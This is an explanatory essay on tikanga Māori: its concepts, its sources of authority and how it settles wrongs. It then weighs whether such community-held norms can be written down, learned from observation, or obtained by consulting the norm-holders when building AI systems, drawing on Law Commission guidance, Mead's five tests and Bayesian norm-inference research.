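# Tikanga Māori and AI: can norms held in community practice be specified for a machine?

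## What tikanga is and where its authority comes from

Tikanga Māori is the body of values, norms, practices and procedures by which Māori, the Indigenous people of Aotearoa New Zealand, work out the right way to act. It governs how a community welcomes visitors, buries its dead, gathers shellfish and settles wrongs, as well as everyday courtesy. It has no authoritative written code. Māori communities maintain it through practice, relationships and speech. New Zealand's courts and Parliament nonetheless increasingly draw on it. In 2022 the Supreme Court confirmed that tikanga would continue to shape the common law (law that judges make through their decisions) where relevant.

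People who build AI systems face a problem those judges already know. A system that helps a hospital deal with a bereaved family, or helps a visitor prepare for a ceremony, will act on some idea of what is right in that setting, and somebody has to supply that idea. When a norm is written down, builders can at least start from the text, but with tikanga it is less obvious what could be supplied or who could supply it.

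### The word and its definitions

The Law Commission, the public body that reviews New Zealand's law, begins *He Poutama*, its 2023 study paper on tikanga, with a definition by Sir Edward Taihakurei Durie, a former chairperson of the Waitangi Tribunal (which inquires into Māori claims against the Crown). Durie defines tikanga as the values, principles, understandings, practices, norms and mechanisms that let a person or community "determine the correct action in te ao Māori", the Māori world. Because the definition includes mechanisms, it covers the ways people arrive at an answer as well as the answers they have reached. A complete list of the rules Māori follow today would therefore leave out part of tikanga as Durie defines it.

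Tika means right, correct or just, and tikanga Māori, in its plainest sense, is the right Māori way of doing things. Mead and Temara (2020) define it this way in *Statement of Tikanga*, which the two professors, one of Ngāti Awa and the other of Tūhoe, gave to the Supreme Court after a two-day meeting of experts. Their definition covers both practice and principle, meaning what people should and should not do and the reasons that shape how they do it.

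*He Aha Te Tikanga Maori* (Williams 1998) cautions lawyers against their tendency to look for rules first. (Joseph Williams drafted the paper and David Williams revised it.) It argues that no Māori word properly conveys "rule", and that tikanga contains few fixed rules and consists mostly of idealised standards of correctness, which people often attribute to famous ancestors. For instance, it is tika to cleanse oneself with fresh water after being near death, but there is no set penalty for not doing so. The Law Commission avoids the phrase "Māori law" for a similar reason. It finds "law" too narrow and thinks "Māori" hides how much practice differs between communities.

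### The concepts as one system

Those communities range in size from the whānau (an extended family) to the hapū (a kin group whose members descend from a named ancestor) to the iwi (the wider tribal grouping of related hapū). There are more than 700 marae, the communal grounds and buildings of Māori communities. People practise tikanga most actively there, and also in homes, businesses, schools, hospitals and, lately, courtrooms.

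The Law Commission sorts the main concepts into five groups. The table gives the ones that matter most here.

| Group | Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Whakapapa | Genealogical connection, which links people to one another, to ancestors and to the natural world |
| Connection | Whanaungatanga | Kinship and the obligations that come with it |
| Balance | Utu | The response that answers a wrong or returns a gift |
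| Balance | Ea | The settled state that follows |
| Status | Mana | Authority, standing and power, which persons and groups hold and which others can raise or lower by how they treat them |
| Status | Tapu | The state of a person, place or thing that others must keep apart from or approach only under restriction |
| Status | Noa | The ordinary or safely balanced state, in which people can act freely |
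| Responsibility | Kaitiakitanga | The duty to guard and care for people, places and resources |
| Responsibility | Manaakitanga | Generosity and care that uphold the mana of others |
| Procedure | Kawa | The set procedures of a marae or a ceremony, usually stricter than tikanga in general |

These concepts are hard to use alone. Whakapapa places a person in lines of descent, and whanaungatanga is the obligation to keep up the relationships those lines create and to treat some other people as kin because of shared experience. A person inherits mana through whakapapa, then gains or loses it by what they do. The anthropologist Joan Metge compared a person's mana to the level of a lake, always rising or falling. Mana also comes with duties. Tāmati Kruger, an expert whose evidence the Law Commission cites, holds that the power and influence dictionaries use to define mana actually result from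 meeting one's responsibilities, and kaitiakitanga and manaakitanga are prominent among those.

Tapu protects mana. The more mana a person has, the more tapu they are and the graver any interference with them. But nobody could live under restriction all the time, so there are procedures for getting back to noa. One is used after a birth, when the family buries the newborn's placenta in tribal land as a physical tie between child and place. Because the placenta is part of a human body, it is tapu and makes the ground tapu too. To make the ground noa again, the family lays a stone from an earth oven on top. The stone is noa because people have cooked with it.

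The legal scholar Nin Tomas objected to treating tikanga as a "grab bag" of principles from which an outsider could pick one, and the Law Commission took up the objection. Experts also disagree about which values to list. Williams names five fundamental values and reports that Durie listed seven and another scholar, Hohepa, six. Only whanaungatanga, mana and utu appear on all three lists. Such disagreement would be a serious defect in a statute, but it probably matters less in tikanga, since anyone who starts from one of the values soon needs the rest.

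Kawa is the procedural part of tikanga, and Temara has called it "tikanga wrapped in tapu". It sets an order of events that people do not change lightly. In a pōwhiri, the ceremony of welcome on a marae, visitors arrive in a state of tapu, and a sequence of calls, speeches and gifts brings them to noa, after which they can eat with their hosts and mix freely.

Even kawa can be set aside, though. Temara told the Law Commission about a party of elders who were travelling through the lands of a hapū to which they were only distantly related when one of them died. They asked to leave his body at the local marae and promised to come back for it. The kawa of that marae required any tūpāpaku (the body of a person who has died) that lay there for more than three days to be buried locally, and the travellers returned too late. They did not dispute the kawa, but spoke of the sorrow and shame of going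 home without him and asked whether they might at least cut his nails and take those. This moved their hosts so much that they broke their own kawa and let the party take him home, which was the tika thing to do.

### A wrong and its settlement

Mead and Temara explain how tikanga deals with wrongs through a story from Ruatāhuna, in Tūhoe country. An elderly woman went to visit a family, and their dog attacked her, tearing her leg and drawing blood. The owners rushed out, took the dog away and tended her injuries. Then they took a valuable piece of pounamu (greenstone) from their treasure box and gave it to her. She accepted it, and that closed the matter.

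The bite was the owners' hara, a wrong that upsets balance. Blood is tapu, so shedding it was a transgression in itself, and the attack also put mana out of balance. The greenstone was utu, and once the woman had accepted it, the matter was ea. Mead elsewhere gives the sequence as take, utu, ea, where a take (pronounced ta-ke) is the reason that calls for action.

Much of the tikanga in this story lies in what the woman could have done but did not. She had every right to impose muru, which has its own protocol and allows the wronged side to take goods from the wrongdoer's side as compensation. If the owners had offered nothing, her wider whānau would also have had a part in the matter, because the attack had affected their mana through whakapapa. No one in the story consulted a scale of payments. People know the usual responses to familiar wrongs, but expert witnesses have told New Zealand's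 courts that restoring balance sometimes takes more than the original loss, and a badly chosen response can leave the wrong unresolved.

An unresolved hara passes to the next generation. Mead and Temara give the example of Rua Kēnana, a Tūhoe prophet who served 18 months in prison after a police raid on his community early in the twentieth century. Parliament pardoned him in 2019, long after his death, and the Act declared his mana and that of his descendants restored.

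Who gets to say that a matter is ea is less clear than the dog story suggests, since there the owners admitted fault and the woman was content. Some of the experts whose evidence the Law Commission gathers hold that those who suffered decide. Mead and Temara accept that in a quarrel within a hapū, the rangatira, or chief, may pronounce an outcome, and that the matter is then ea even if one side still thinks the result unfair. The two positions are compatible if people must accept the process but need not be satisfied with the result. The legal scholars Jacinta Ruru and Mihiata Pirini have said roughly that in evidence. Still, someone who only watched the greenstone change hands could not tell whose decision had settled the matter.

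### Where the authority comes from

According to Mead and Temara, the customs or rules of tikanga have standing when the people maintain and observe them in practice, whereas a statute binds because a parliament passed it. Williams concludes that members of the community are therefore themselves the "judges" and "lawmakers". They do this at hui, gatherings where people talk through whatever is at stake. A leader who takes them in a direction they do not want will face correction and, in time, a rival.

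To count as tikanga, a practice needs some basis in inherited principles as well as present observance. Mead describes tikanga as procedures based on precedent and usually validated by more than one generation. Williams says that a proposition is not custom law if it conflicts with basic principles from the ancestors. Practice and principle normally agree, but a community could find that it has been doing something for years that conflicts with its own principles. In that case, an accurate record of its conduct would be a poor guide to its tikanga.

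Authority is also local. The Law Commission describes Māori groups as keeping responsibility for their own tikanga, and connects this with a general preference for local autonomy. Durie wrote that control by a central authority was "antithetical to the Maori system". So no body could certify one version for everybody. *Tikanga Māori in Aotearoa New Zealand law*, by the lawyers Brown, Hardcastle and colleagues (2024), follows the Commission in separating tikanga Māori, the core beliefs and values that Māori broadly share, from tikanga ā-iwi, the tikanga of a particular iwi. Mead and Temara make a similar distinction between constant principles and the ways people carry them out, which vary between iwi, hapū and whānau. In Temara's story, the three-day limit was the kawa of one marae, while respect for the tapu of the dead is common to all marae.

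The evidence for a shared core is fairly good. The lawyers Natalie Coates and Horiana Irwin-Easthope reviewed expert evidence on tikanga from court and Waitangi Tribunal proceedings, and the Law Commission checked its choice of concepts against their review. Witnesses from many different iwi and hapū, speaking about fisheries, land, water and crime, relied on the same concepts and explained them in similar ways. But people can agree that mana matters and still disagree a lot about what it requires in a particular situation, which is usually what a decision-maker has to work out.

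### How people learn it, and how it changes

People pick up tikanga by being around it. Mead and Temara also list more deliberate channels: wānanga (places and gatherings for learning), oratory, ceremonial calls, songs and laments, recitations of whakapapa, proverbs and stories. More of it now appears in print, but it still exists as unwritten convention. The basic ideas are widely known. Some of the rest is tapu, and experts keep it among themselves. Only a small group with the right training and standing would use certain karakia (ritual incantations).

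Colonisation broke many of these channels. It separated many Māori from their land and culture and left them unfamiliar with tikanga. Metge told the Law Commission that the word did not regain prominence until the 1980s. Tikanga today is thus partly recovered, which is one reason practice varies and people argue about it.

Tikanga has also always changed. A recent example is a rāhui, a ban that people place on an area or an activity by making it tapu. In late 2017 the iwi Te Kawerau ā Maki placed a rāhui on the Waitākere forest, near Auckland, to keep people out because a disease called kauri dieback was threatening the kauri trees there. The iwi judged that central and local government were doing too little, and acted without them. It exercised kaitiakitanga by using an old procedure against a new threat. According to Mead and Temara, the whole community generally respected the rāhui, partly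 because more people now know what a rāhui is and partly because the iwi gave a reason that made sense to them.

On 9 December 2019 the volcanic island Whakaari, also called White Island, erupted and killed 22 people. Two of the bodies were never recovered and are thought to be in the sea. Several iwi, Ngāti Awa among them, imposed a rāhui that at first banned all activity on the water, including swimming, and later only fishing and gathering seafood. The Eastern Bay of Plenty depends on its beaches, and the ban came just before the summer holidays, so it cost local businesses money. Mead and Temara report that people still overwhelmingly kept to it. They give no compliance figures, and Mead belongs to one of the iwi that imposed the rāhui, so "overwhelmingly" is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

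In the early 1800s the Tūhoe leader Mihi-ki-te-kapua placed a rāhui over a stretch of coast where her son had died. When some of the people who had moved away came back, she told them not to return yet, since they might unwittingly eat her son's remains, and she raised a war party that killed many of them. By 2019 the reason for keeping people from gathering food where someone had died had changed little, and the procedure was recognisably the same. But enforcement had changed, and the public now included many people who were not Māori. This fits the Law Commission's description of tikanga as adapting to circumstances while holding to stable underlying values.

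### Why an earlier decision does not bind

Mead and Temara explain that when something new comes up, people go back to the fundamental principles and to what was done in similar situations before. The Law Commission cautions against equating this with the common-law doctrine of precedent, *stare decisis*, under which a court must follow earlier judgments of the same or a higher court when the facts are comparable. In tikanga, earlier cases guide people's thinking but do not decide new ones. Two very similar situations can end quite differently, and both outcomes can be right, provided that each responds to its context and fits the underlying concepts.

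If a rule has authority because people maintain it now, making an old decision binding takes authority from them and gives it to whoever recorded the decision. Williams describes something like this happening in the Native Land Court, a colonial court that from 1864 decided who owned customary land. One principle of Māori land tenure is ahikaroa, keeping one's fires burning on the land, which expresses an enduring relationship between people and a place. The court ruled that anyone absent for three generations lost their ahikaroa for good. But absent people could keep up their ties to land in other ways, so the court gave land to some individuals who had no right to it in tikanga and shut out kin groups who had maintained their connection.

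Williams concludes from this that codification, the turning of customary norms into an authoritative written text, is "the very antithesis of tikanga Maori", because it freezes what is tika at one moment. The Land Court's rule does not quite prove that much. It was a bright-line rule, outsiders made it, and the state enforced it. Any of those three features might have done the damage even if the rule had not been written down. Tomas thought that a framework of principles could stay flexible, since people can apply the same principle to different situations and get very different results. Williams was also willing to set out the base values in writing, but refused to prescribe conduct.

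### Three ways to specify a norm for an AI system

An AI system's specification is whatever determines how it should behave. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text until they can produce text, then train further to make their output useful and acceptable. A developer who wants a model to respect a norm can write the norm down, train the model on examples or feedback, or have it ask for guidance.

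Writing a norm down means stating it as a rule ("do this when that happens") or as a principle that needs judgement. Developers can then give the text to the model as standing instructions each time it is used, or they can use the text during training. In training, the model drafts answers, people or another model grade them against the text, and the training process makes highly graded answers more likely. A written norm has the advantage that anyone can read it and object to it, but the system gets only what the writers managed to put into words.

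Developers can train a model on examples or feedback instead of a stated norm. The simplest way is to show the model many cases of what people did or said and adjust it until it produces similar things. With feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those marks, and developers train the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In both methods the norm is implicit in the pattern of the cases, so nobody has to be able to put it into words. Working out a group's norms from what its members do is called norm inference. It can pick up things that people know how to do but could not explain. It can also pick up accidents and bad habits, and nobody can simply read off what it has learned.

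A developer can have the system ask the norm-holders, the people whose practice and agreement keep the norm in force. The developer then specifies the procedure for asking but not the answer. The procedure has to cover when the system should stop, whom it should ask, what it should do with the reply, and what happens if no reply comes. Asking is slower than the alternatives, and useless when there is nobody to ask.

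Temara's story of the dead traveller shows the difference. Suppose a system had to advise on what to do with the body. A written specification might well include the three-day limit, and the system would then advise burial at the local marae, which was correct by the kawa but turned out to be wrong. The writers could add an exception for great sorrow, but most deaths bring sorrow, and the hosts made this exception because of a particular speech addressed to them. If a system were trained on that community's past burials, its data would show the limit being kept again and again, perhaps with a rare departure that looked like noise. A system that asked the hosts before the travellers had spoken would probably also have been told about the three days, and would have needed to ask again afterwards.

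Real systems mix the methods. A written text can specify when a model should ask people, and their answers can become training examples for the next model. So the disagreement about tikanga is largely over which method should take priority, and whether to begin at all. One view is that people can write tikanga down for a machine, as long as they write principles and questions rather than fixed rules. Another is that a system can learn tikanga by watching what people do, which is how people learn much of it themselves. A third is that the system, or whoever runs it, has to ask those who hold tikanga, because their say is part of what makes an answer right. A fourth is that nobody should put tikanga into outside systems, because it loses its authority once it leaves the community that keeps it.

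## The view that tikanga can be written down as principles and questions

Māori experts already write tikanga down for people who did not grow up with it. Mead and Temara did so for the Supreme Court. The Law Commission did so for lawyers and officials, with help from experts at Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori tertiary institution. Someone who wants to specify tikanga in writing for an AI system could therefore argue that they would be doing the same thing for a new kind of reader. Their text would state principles and list questions to ask about a situation. It would leave out fixed rules like the three-generation limit that did harm in the Native Land Court.

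### Why principles might not harden into rules

A text like this is worth writing only if the principles are widely shared and outlast particular practices. The expert evidence from many iwi suggests that they are widely shared. The Law Commission named five underlying values in 2001 (whanaungatanga, mana, tapu, utu and kaitiakitanga), and all five appear in its longer 2023 list, which suggests that they last. But the same body drew up both lists, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

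Principles can last while absorbing outside influence. Judges of the Native Appellate Court complained in 1906 that it was getting harder to separate genuine custom from the "incrustations" of Pākehā (European New Zealander) ideas. Williams points out that judges never tried to strip English common law of what it took from Roman or canon law. If he is right, a specification can describe the principles Māori hold today without reconstructing those held before European contact.

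Nin Tomas made the best-known argument that principles can survive being written down. *The Coherent Zeal That Nin Tomas Brought to Her Responsibilities*, by her colleague Harris, describes how Tomas's 2006 doctoral thesis used old Land Court proceedings and Waitangi Tribunal evidence to show how Māori might prove a custom well enough for a court to enforce it. She answered the fear that a structured framework would turn principles into fixed rules by arguing that principles are by nature "flexible tools", and the Law Commission agrees with her.

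A principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh, whereas a rule fixes the result whenever its condition is met, even in circumstances it doesn't mention. Joan Metge gave the Law Commission an example. A man had lived for many years among a related hapū, and when he died they took him to their marae. His family came from his homeland to claim him, but all their speakers were women, and under the strict kawa of that marae only men could speak. The hosts set the kawa aside because they could not deprive the family of the right to claim their dead. A system given only the rule would have had no grounds for advising this, but one also given the principles of generosity and love towards the bereaved would have had some. The hosts' generosity so impressed the family that they left him where he was, which would have been harder to foresee.

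This supports Tomas on what principles can do, though institutions may still use them as rules. A majority of New Zealand's Supreme Court warned in 2022 that it is dangerous to apply tikanga principles as if they were rules that shut out context. Tomas wanted more certainty in at least one area. In *Takamore v Clarke* (2012), the Supreme Court left a Māori man's burial to the executor of his will, who had to take tikanga into account but did not have to follow it. Harris reports that Tomas thought this wrong. She favoured a default rule under which, if tikanga would expect the wider family to bring the body home, that expectation would prevail unless the dead person had formally chosen otherwise. She had good reasons, because a judge who need only weigh tikanga can decide against it every time. AI developers will probably also be drawn to rules, since it is much easier to check whether a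 model has followed a rule than whether it has weighed a principle well.

### Mead's five tests

Hirini Moko Mead, who wrote the Supreme Court statement with Temara, closes his book *Tikanga Māori* with five tests for questions that tradition does not directly cover, such as surrogate motherhood and genetic engineering. Munn (2023) applies each test to AI in *The five tests*.

A person using the tests first asks whether the proposal would breach the tapu of a person, place or thing. Munn thinks a technology that flagrantly does so should go no further unless some large benefit justifies applying the other tests. His example, taken from the Māori technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru, is face-recognition databases that store images of the dead, who are highly tapu, together with images of the living. To help a system avoid such breaches, Munn suggests that developers work with Māori experts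 to compile a database of what is tapu and what makes it so. A language model can take in the same knowledge as ordinary prose, so the database may no longer be necessary. But some of the knowledge goes out of date quickly. A place where someone has drowned is tapu until people hold a ceremony to lift the tapu, and somebody has to tell the system that they have held it.

Mauri is the life force or vital quality of a person, place or thing, and Mead describes the mauri test as one of risks to life. He gives the example of transplanting a pig's heart into a person, which may save the patient but kills the pig, and the living heart keeps some of its mauri. For AI, Munn looks at harm to communities and environments, including the electricity and water used and the carbon emitted in training and running a model. He suggests measuring this harm with the Mauri Model, a framework that Morgan and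 Brian described in 2006 for assessing water quality. Participants score a project's effect on mauri in four spheres, from −2 if it would destroy mauri to +2 if it would enhance it, and decide how much weight to give each sphere. In the case Morgan and Brian considered, the weights were 40% for the ecosystem, 30% for the hapū, 20% for the community and 10% for the whānau.

Suppose people score a proposed data centre at −1 for the ecosystem, 0 for the hapū, +1 for the community and +2 for the whānau who would work there. The weighted sum is (0.4 × −1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 0, so the project looks neutral. With equal weights, the scores average +0.5 and the project looks beneficial. The choice of weights can therefore settle the answer. The Mauri Model leaves that choice to the community, so only the people affected can complete the written method.

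When the tapu or mauri test turns up a likely breach, users apply the take-utu-ea test by asking what response would settle it. Mead imagines a drug company that fails to warn patients in a trial about known side effects, then accepts responsibility and pays compensation that satisfies them. Munn expects AI cases to be messier, because many people contribute to a system's decisions and its workings are often opaque. He argues that companies will not reliably make amends unless the law forces them to. The utu, or response, might be compensation, changes to the code, adding or removing training data, or a closer relationship with the harmed community.

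For the precedent test, people look for an event in Māori tradition that might help them understand the new issue. Munn chooses the story of Tāne, who fought his older brother Whiro and climbed through the heavens to bring back three baskets of knowledge. Taiuru has argued that data is a modern basket of knowledge, and Munn concludes that Māori should take hold of it, or at least contest other people's control of it. The test does not determine which story to use or what to take from it, so someone else might observe that Tāne brought the baskets back for humanity and draw a lesson about sharing.

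If none of this settles the matter, Mead falls back on a set of principles: whanaungatanga, manaakitanga, mana, noa and tika. Munn turns them into questions for developers. Does the product help people stay connected with their kin? Does it divide people or bring them together? Does it build up its users' mana, or wear it down for short-term profit? For noa, he suggests an education campaign in which developers listen to a community's worries until the technology becomes ordinary. The last resort is tika, where developers consider whether the technology is right "ethically, culturally, spiritually, and medically". This is close to the question people began with. I don't think that is a flaw in a method for human deliberation, but it means developers can't count on the method to always give them an answer.

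Mead stresses that the tests yield "a position, not the definitive position", and that different communities will reach different ones. Munn repeats this, but he also proposes that companies weight all five tests by their importance to the developer and the users, then score a product on each to find what needs improving. A team could use the scores to compare versions of its product, but a good score for mauri could also make up for a bad one on tapu, which fits poorly with his treatment of a flagrant breach of tapu as a non-starter. Munn concedes that his measures are improvised and incomplete. He worries more about co-option, in which a company picks a few Māori concepts for prestige and commits to nothing.

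Munn mostly uses the tests to judge whether and how to build a technology. A model advising a family instead needs a way to work out what is right among particular people.

### The Law Commission's guide

The Law Commission offers something nearer to that in a three-step guide for people in law and policy:

1. Identify the tikanga that the facts engage. Users go through kinship, then mana, tapu and noa, then responsibilities such as kaitiakitanga and manaakitanga, then the take and what utu might bring about ea. They finish with any other concepts and any procedures that people have used or could use.
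2. Identify relevant oral traditions, such as proverbs, songs and laments.
3. Identify similar situations, looking first within the whānau, hapū and iwi concerned and then further afield.

The order is deliberate. The Commission wants to stop users from seizing on one powerful concept, especially mana, and missing the rest.

It applies the guide to six invented cases. In one, six trusts own land in the central North Island and run a honey business together as a limited partnership. Their families are all related, and they feel the bond strongly because six of their shared ancestors died in one battle in the late eighteenth century. Each trust employs its own families to collect honey and supply it under contract. A cyclone sweeps away the honey-producing land of trusts 1 and 2 and floods their families' homes. The families of trusts 3 and 4 stop work for four weeks to help clear the silt,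 without telling the business, while those of trusts 5 and 6 keep collecting honey.

Four of the eight directors consider a claim against the families of trusts 3 and 4 for breach of contract. The contracts excuse a failure to supply after an "act of God", but that probably does not protect these families, whose own land and homes were not damaged. The trustees of trusts 3 and 4 reply that their families followed tikanga, and that the families of trusts 5 and 6 breached it by not helping.

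At the first step, the Law Commission finds that whanaungatanga is strongly engaged and created two sets of duties. The four groups of families whom the cyclone spared owed love and generosity to their stricken relatives, and also to all their relatives in the partnership, whose income depended on the honey. Everyone's mana was therefore at stake. Tapu and noa mattered less, because the damaged land deserved respect but nobody had to keep off it. The families of trusts 1 and 2 had their own duty, as kaitiaki (guardians), to restore the land.

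| Families | Duty after the cyclone | Duty to the partnership | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts 1 and 2 | Restore their damaged land | Excused | May owe a return gift in future |
| Trusts 3 and 4 | Met | Not met | Acknowledge the failure with a gift |
| Trusts 5 and 6 | Not met | Met | Acknowledge the failure with a gift |

So both sides had failed someone. The Commission suggests that the trustees call a hui (meeting), where the families of trusts 3 to 6 could offer koha (gifts) to those they had neglected. If the recipients accept, the matter is ea (settled). A reader who looked only at kinship would probably have sided with the families who helped, and one who looked only at the contract would have sided with the directors.

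The second step adds a proverb about sharing a burden equally. The third adds two examples of what others did. Many nearby businesses kept working after the cyclone but gave koha to those it had hurt, so stopping work was not the only acceptable way to help. Three years earlier, a hapū from the same iwi had refused to supply crayfish to a joint venture because stocks were running low. It told its partners and offered to give up its share of the profit. They paid it a share anyway and changed the supply contracts to allow for such refusals. Compared with what the hapū did, the silence of the families of trusts 3 and 4 seems to be a large part of what they did wrong, and changing the honey contracts seems a sensible next step.

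A capable language model could follow these steps and produce a similar analysis. But the case is a poor test of whether that analysis would be right, because the Commission invented the families, the earlier incidents and the tikanga, and also worked out the answer. It describes the tikanga in its cases at a high level, as one realistic way of doing things. In a real dispute, somebody would have to find out what the families owed one another and which past events they thought relevant.

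The Law Commission says the guide alone "will not equip users to competently undertake tikanga analysis", and that in many situations they will need advice from pūkenga, recognised experts in tikanga. It advises users not to ask pūkenga to fill in the guide, since pūkenga do not need one and may not be able to work within it. Users should instead ask them which concepts matter, perhaps beginning with how the people and places are connected, and put the answers into the analysis. The Commission also acknowledges that a structured guide in some ways runs against the flexibility of tikanga, and leaves users to judge how rigorously to apply the guide.

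Its caution about English legal vocabulary also applies to language models, since so much of their training text is in English. Words like "right" and "title" carry assumptions about individual ownership that do not hold in tikanga. A model could correctly define mana as authority and still reason about it as if it were a manager's authority over staff.

### Written frameworks for AI

Several Māori organisations and researchers have written frameworks specifically for AI and data, including Taiuru's recent *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*. According to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), an article the outlet says it generated with AI, Taiuru's framework helps Māori communities judge whether a system fits tikanga. They examine how its makers collect, store and use information, and whether Māori keep authority over knowledge that came from them. To pass,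 a builder would need to be able to answer those questions before asking a community to adopt the system.

ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026) sets out Taiuru's more procedural framework for government agencies in four steps. An agency defines which of its data is Māori data, engages with the communities responsible for that data, labels it by sensitivity, and writes principles from tikanga and the Treaty of Waitangi into its existing rules for managing data. The labels include tapu, noa and rāhui, and software can process them. For example, a system could refuse to train on any record labelled tapu. But a label fixes a state that changes with circumstances, so its accuracy depends on the agency's relationship with the people who can revise it. Few agencies seem ready for this. When Taiuru sent official information requests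 to 31 government departments and Crown agents, most had no working definition of Māori data.

Hudson (2019) had earlier turned tikanga concepts into questions about anyone who wants to use Māori data. Under whakapapa, the question is whether the user already has a relationship with the data, and under pūkenga, whether they have the experience to use it in a culturally appropriate way. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for a group of iwi leaders, published a framework that focuses more on systems already running. It calls for regular checks for bias, clear accountability, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). Similarly, under government guidance on data.govt.nz, businesses should know why they need Māori data at all, work with Māori to fill gaps in it, and document how their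 AI uses it.

Builders can act on most of this advice now, but nearly all of it is about handling data and controlling systems, and very little is about what a model should tell a grieving family. The Nukutere Model from the University of Waikato is closer to that in aim, since its designers want to identify tikanga that developers can build into algorithms to support connections within whānau. But its factors, such as affirming Māori language and knowledge, are broad enough that two developers could follow them faithfully and build systems that behave quite differently.

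### How AI companies write their own specifications

AI companies have been moving towards principles in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", the company says that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It retired much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Anthropic likewise favours good values and judgement over strict rules in the January 2026 version of its constitution. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, and it keeps a short list of things the model must never do.

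Two leading companies now train their models to apply written principles. This helps the case for writing tikanga down, because such principles are useful only to a reader who can apply them. The pairing of broad values with a few firm limits also loosely resembles tikanga and kawa. However, a marae can set its kawa aside for a good enough reason, while Anthropic wants its firm limits to hold however good the argument against them seems.

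The documents differ from tikanga in whom the model mainly serves. OpenAI's document makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Suppose one of the honey company's directors asked a model to draft the claim for breach of contract. A model serving him faithfully would normally draft a good claim. A model working from the Law Commission's guide would have to consider families who were not in the conversation, and would probably suggest a hui first. A model following OpenAI's document might also suggest a hui if it inferred that the director cared about those relationships, but under tikanga he would owe something to those relatives whether or not he cared.

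### What a model still lacks once it has the principles

A model lacks, among other things, information about particular people and places. Its training may cover the importance of whakapapa but not who is related to whom, or which kawa a particular marae follows. Users can supply some of this, and a written specification can direct the model to prompt them for it.

Agreement is harder for a model to supply. Another of the Law Commission's cases concerns a greenstone club, a pendant and a cloak. Over a century ago, a chief declared on his deathbed that the oldest child of each generation should look after the family's treasures. The latest custodian, also close to death, left these three to his youngest son and daughter-in-law, who had cared for him. The Commission suggests that the couple might keep some or all of them for the son's lifetime, after which they would go to the oldest child.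 But it thinks the "right" custodian matters less than how the family reaches its decision, and whether everyone can meet their responsibilities along the way. Even if a model proposed the arrangement the family would have chosen, the family would still need to meet and agree to it.

Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, told The Spinoff that AI does not understand what respect looks like to Māori, or how it is rooted in ceremonies such as pōwhiri. A model can describe a pōwhiri, but someone who has attended many has also learned when a speech has gone on too long and when a silence means that something is wrong, and a list of principles contains very little of that knowledge. The Law Commission similarly notes that the tikanga implicit in a situation is obvious to pūkenga without any guide. They acquired much of that ability by taking part and watching others.

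## The view that such norms can be learned by watching what people do

Mead and Temara hold that people learn tikanga partly through everyday exposure and keep its rules in force by following them. If so, perhaps a machine could also learn tikanga by watching, since a careful observer should be able to work out which rules people are following from what they do.

Children can learn norms by watching very little behaviour. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds saw one person do something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object, then protested when someone else used it differently. They had taken a single demonstration as showing how people ought to use the object. Older children can also learn how people behave across a whole community. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, researchers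 showed children a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood where people behaved either well or badly. The children guessed how people there would act in situations they had not seen, and changed their own behaviour only in that neighbourhood. Their views on how people should behave stayed the same, so they had learned the local custom without coming to approve of it.

Watching and joining in can be a community's main way of teaching. *Attention Paid by Children of Rural Mapuche, Urban Mapuche and Non-Indigenous Chilean Backgrounds* draws on research in Indigenous communities of the Americas, where adults include children in family and community work and encourage them to watch closely even when nobody is addressing them. That research is not about Māori.

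### From repeated conduct to a shared norm

A person may do something because they want to or because a norm calls for it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that observers distinguish the two by comparing individuals, since desires differ from person to person while a norm applies to everyone in the same setting. If one diner in a foreign cafeteria carries a tray across the room to return it, perhaps that diner likes to be tidy. If most diners do it, even though the walk is a nuisance, a shared norm becomes the better explanation.

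Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose an observer near a cemetery gate initially gives a 10% chance that there is a norm of washing one's hands at the tap on the way out. The observer assumes that 90% of people would wash if the norm existed and 30% would wash if it didn't. Seeing someone wash is then three times as likely with the norm as without it, so each person who washes triples the odds that the norm exists.

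| What the observer sees | Effect on the odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| First person washes | × 3 | 25% |
| Second person washes | × 3 | 50% |
| Third person washes | × 3 | 75% |
| Fourth person washes | × 3 | 90% |
| Fifth person walks past the tap | ÷ 7 | 56% |
| Someone calls the fifth person back | × 10 | 93% |

The last row assumes that people would call someone back half the time if the norm existed and 5% of the time if it did not. A breach that draws a rebuke can therefore leave the observer more confident that the norm exists than before the breach. The effort an action takes also affects how strong the evidence is. If the tap were at the far end of the cemetery, perhaps only 5% of people would use it without a norm. Seeing one person make the trip would then multiply the odds that the norm exists by 18, raising the probability from 10% to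 67%, provided that people with the norm still made the effort.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this. They gave 200 American adults two short stories, one about returning a tray and one about dropping litter. In each, somebody broke a possible norm and a bystander either objected or said nothing. Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after the breach, and more likely again if the bystander objected, as the mathematics predicts.

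The study also compared models of how norms work. In the model that best fit participants' judgements on average (a correlation of 0.939), norms change both what people want and, separately, what they do. Two simpler models were close behind, at 0.931 and 0.905, and fit better on the tray story. A model with norms but no desires fit poorly, at 0.384 and 0.461 on the two stories, so an observer who ignores what people want will probably misjudge the norms too. Many participants were already sure the norms existed, so the experiment is better evidence of how people revise their confidence in a familiar norm than of how they discover a new one.

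### Norms as tests on a history

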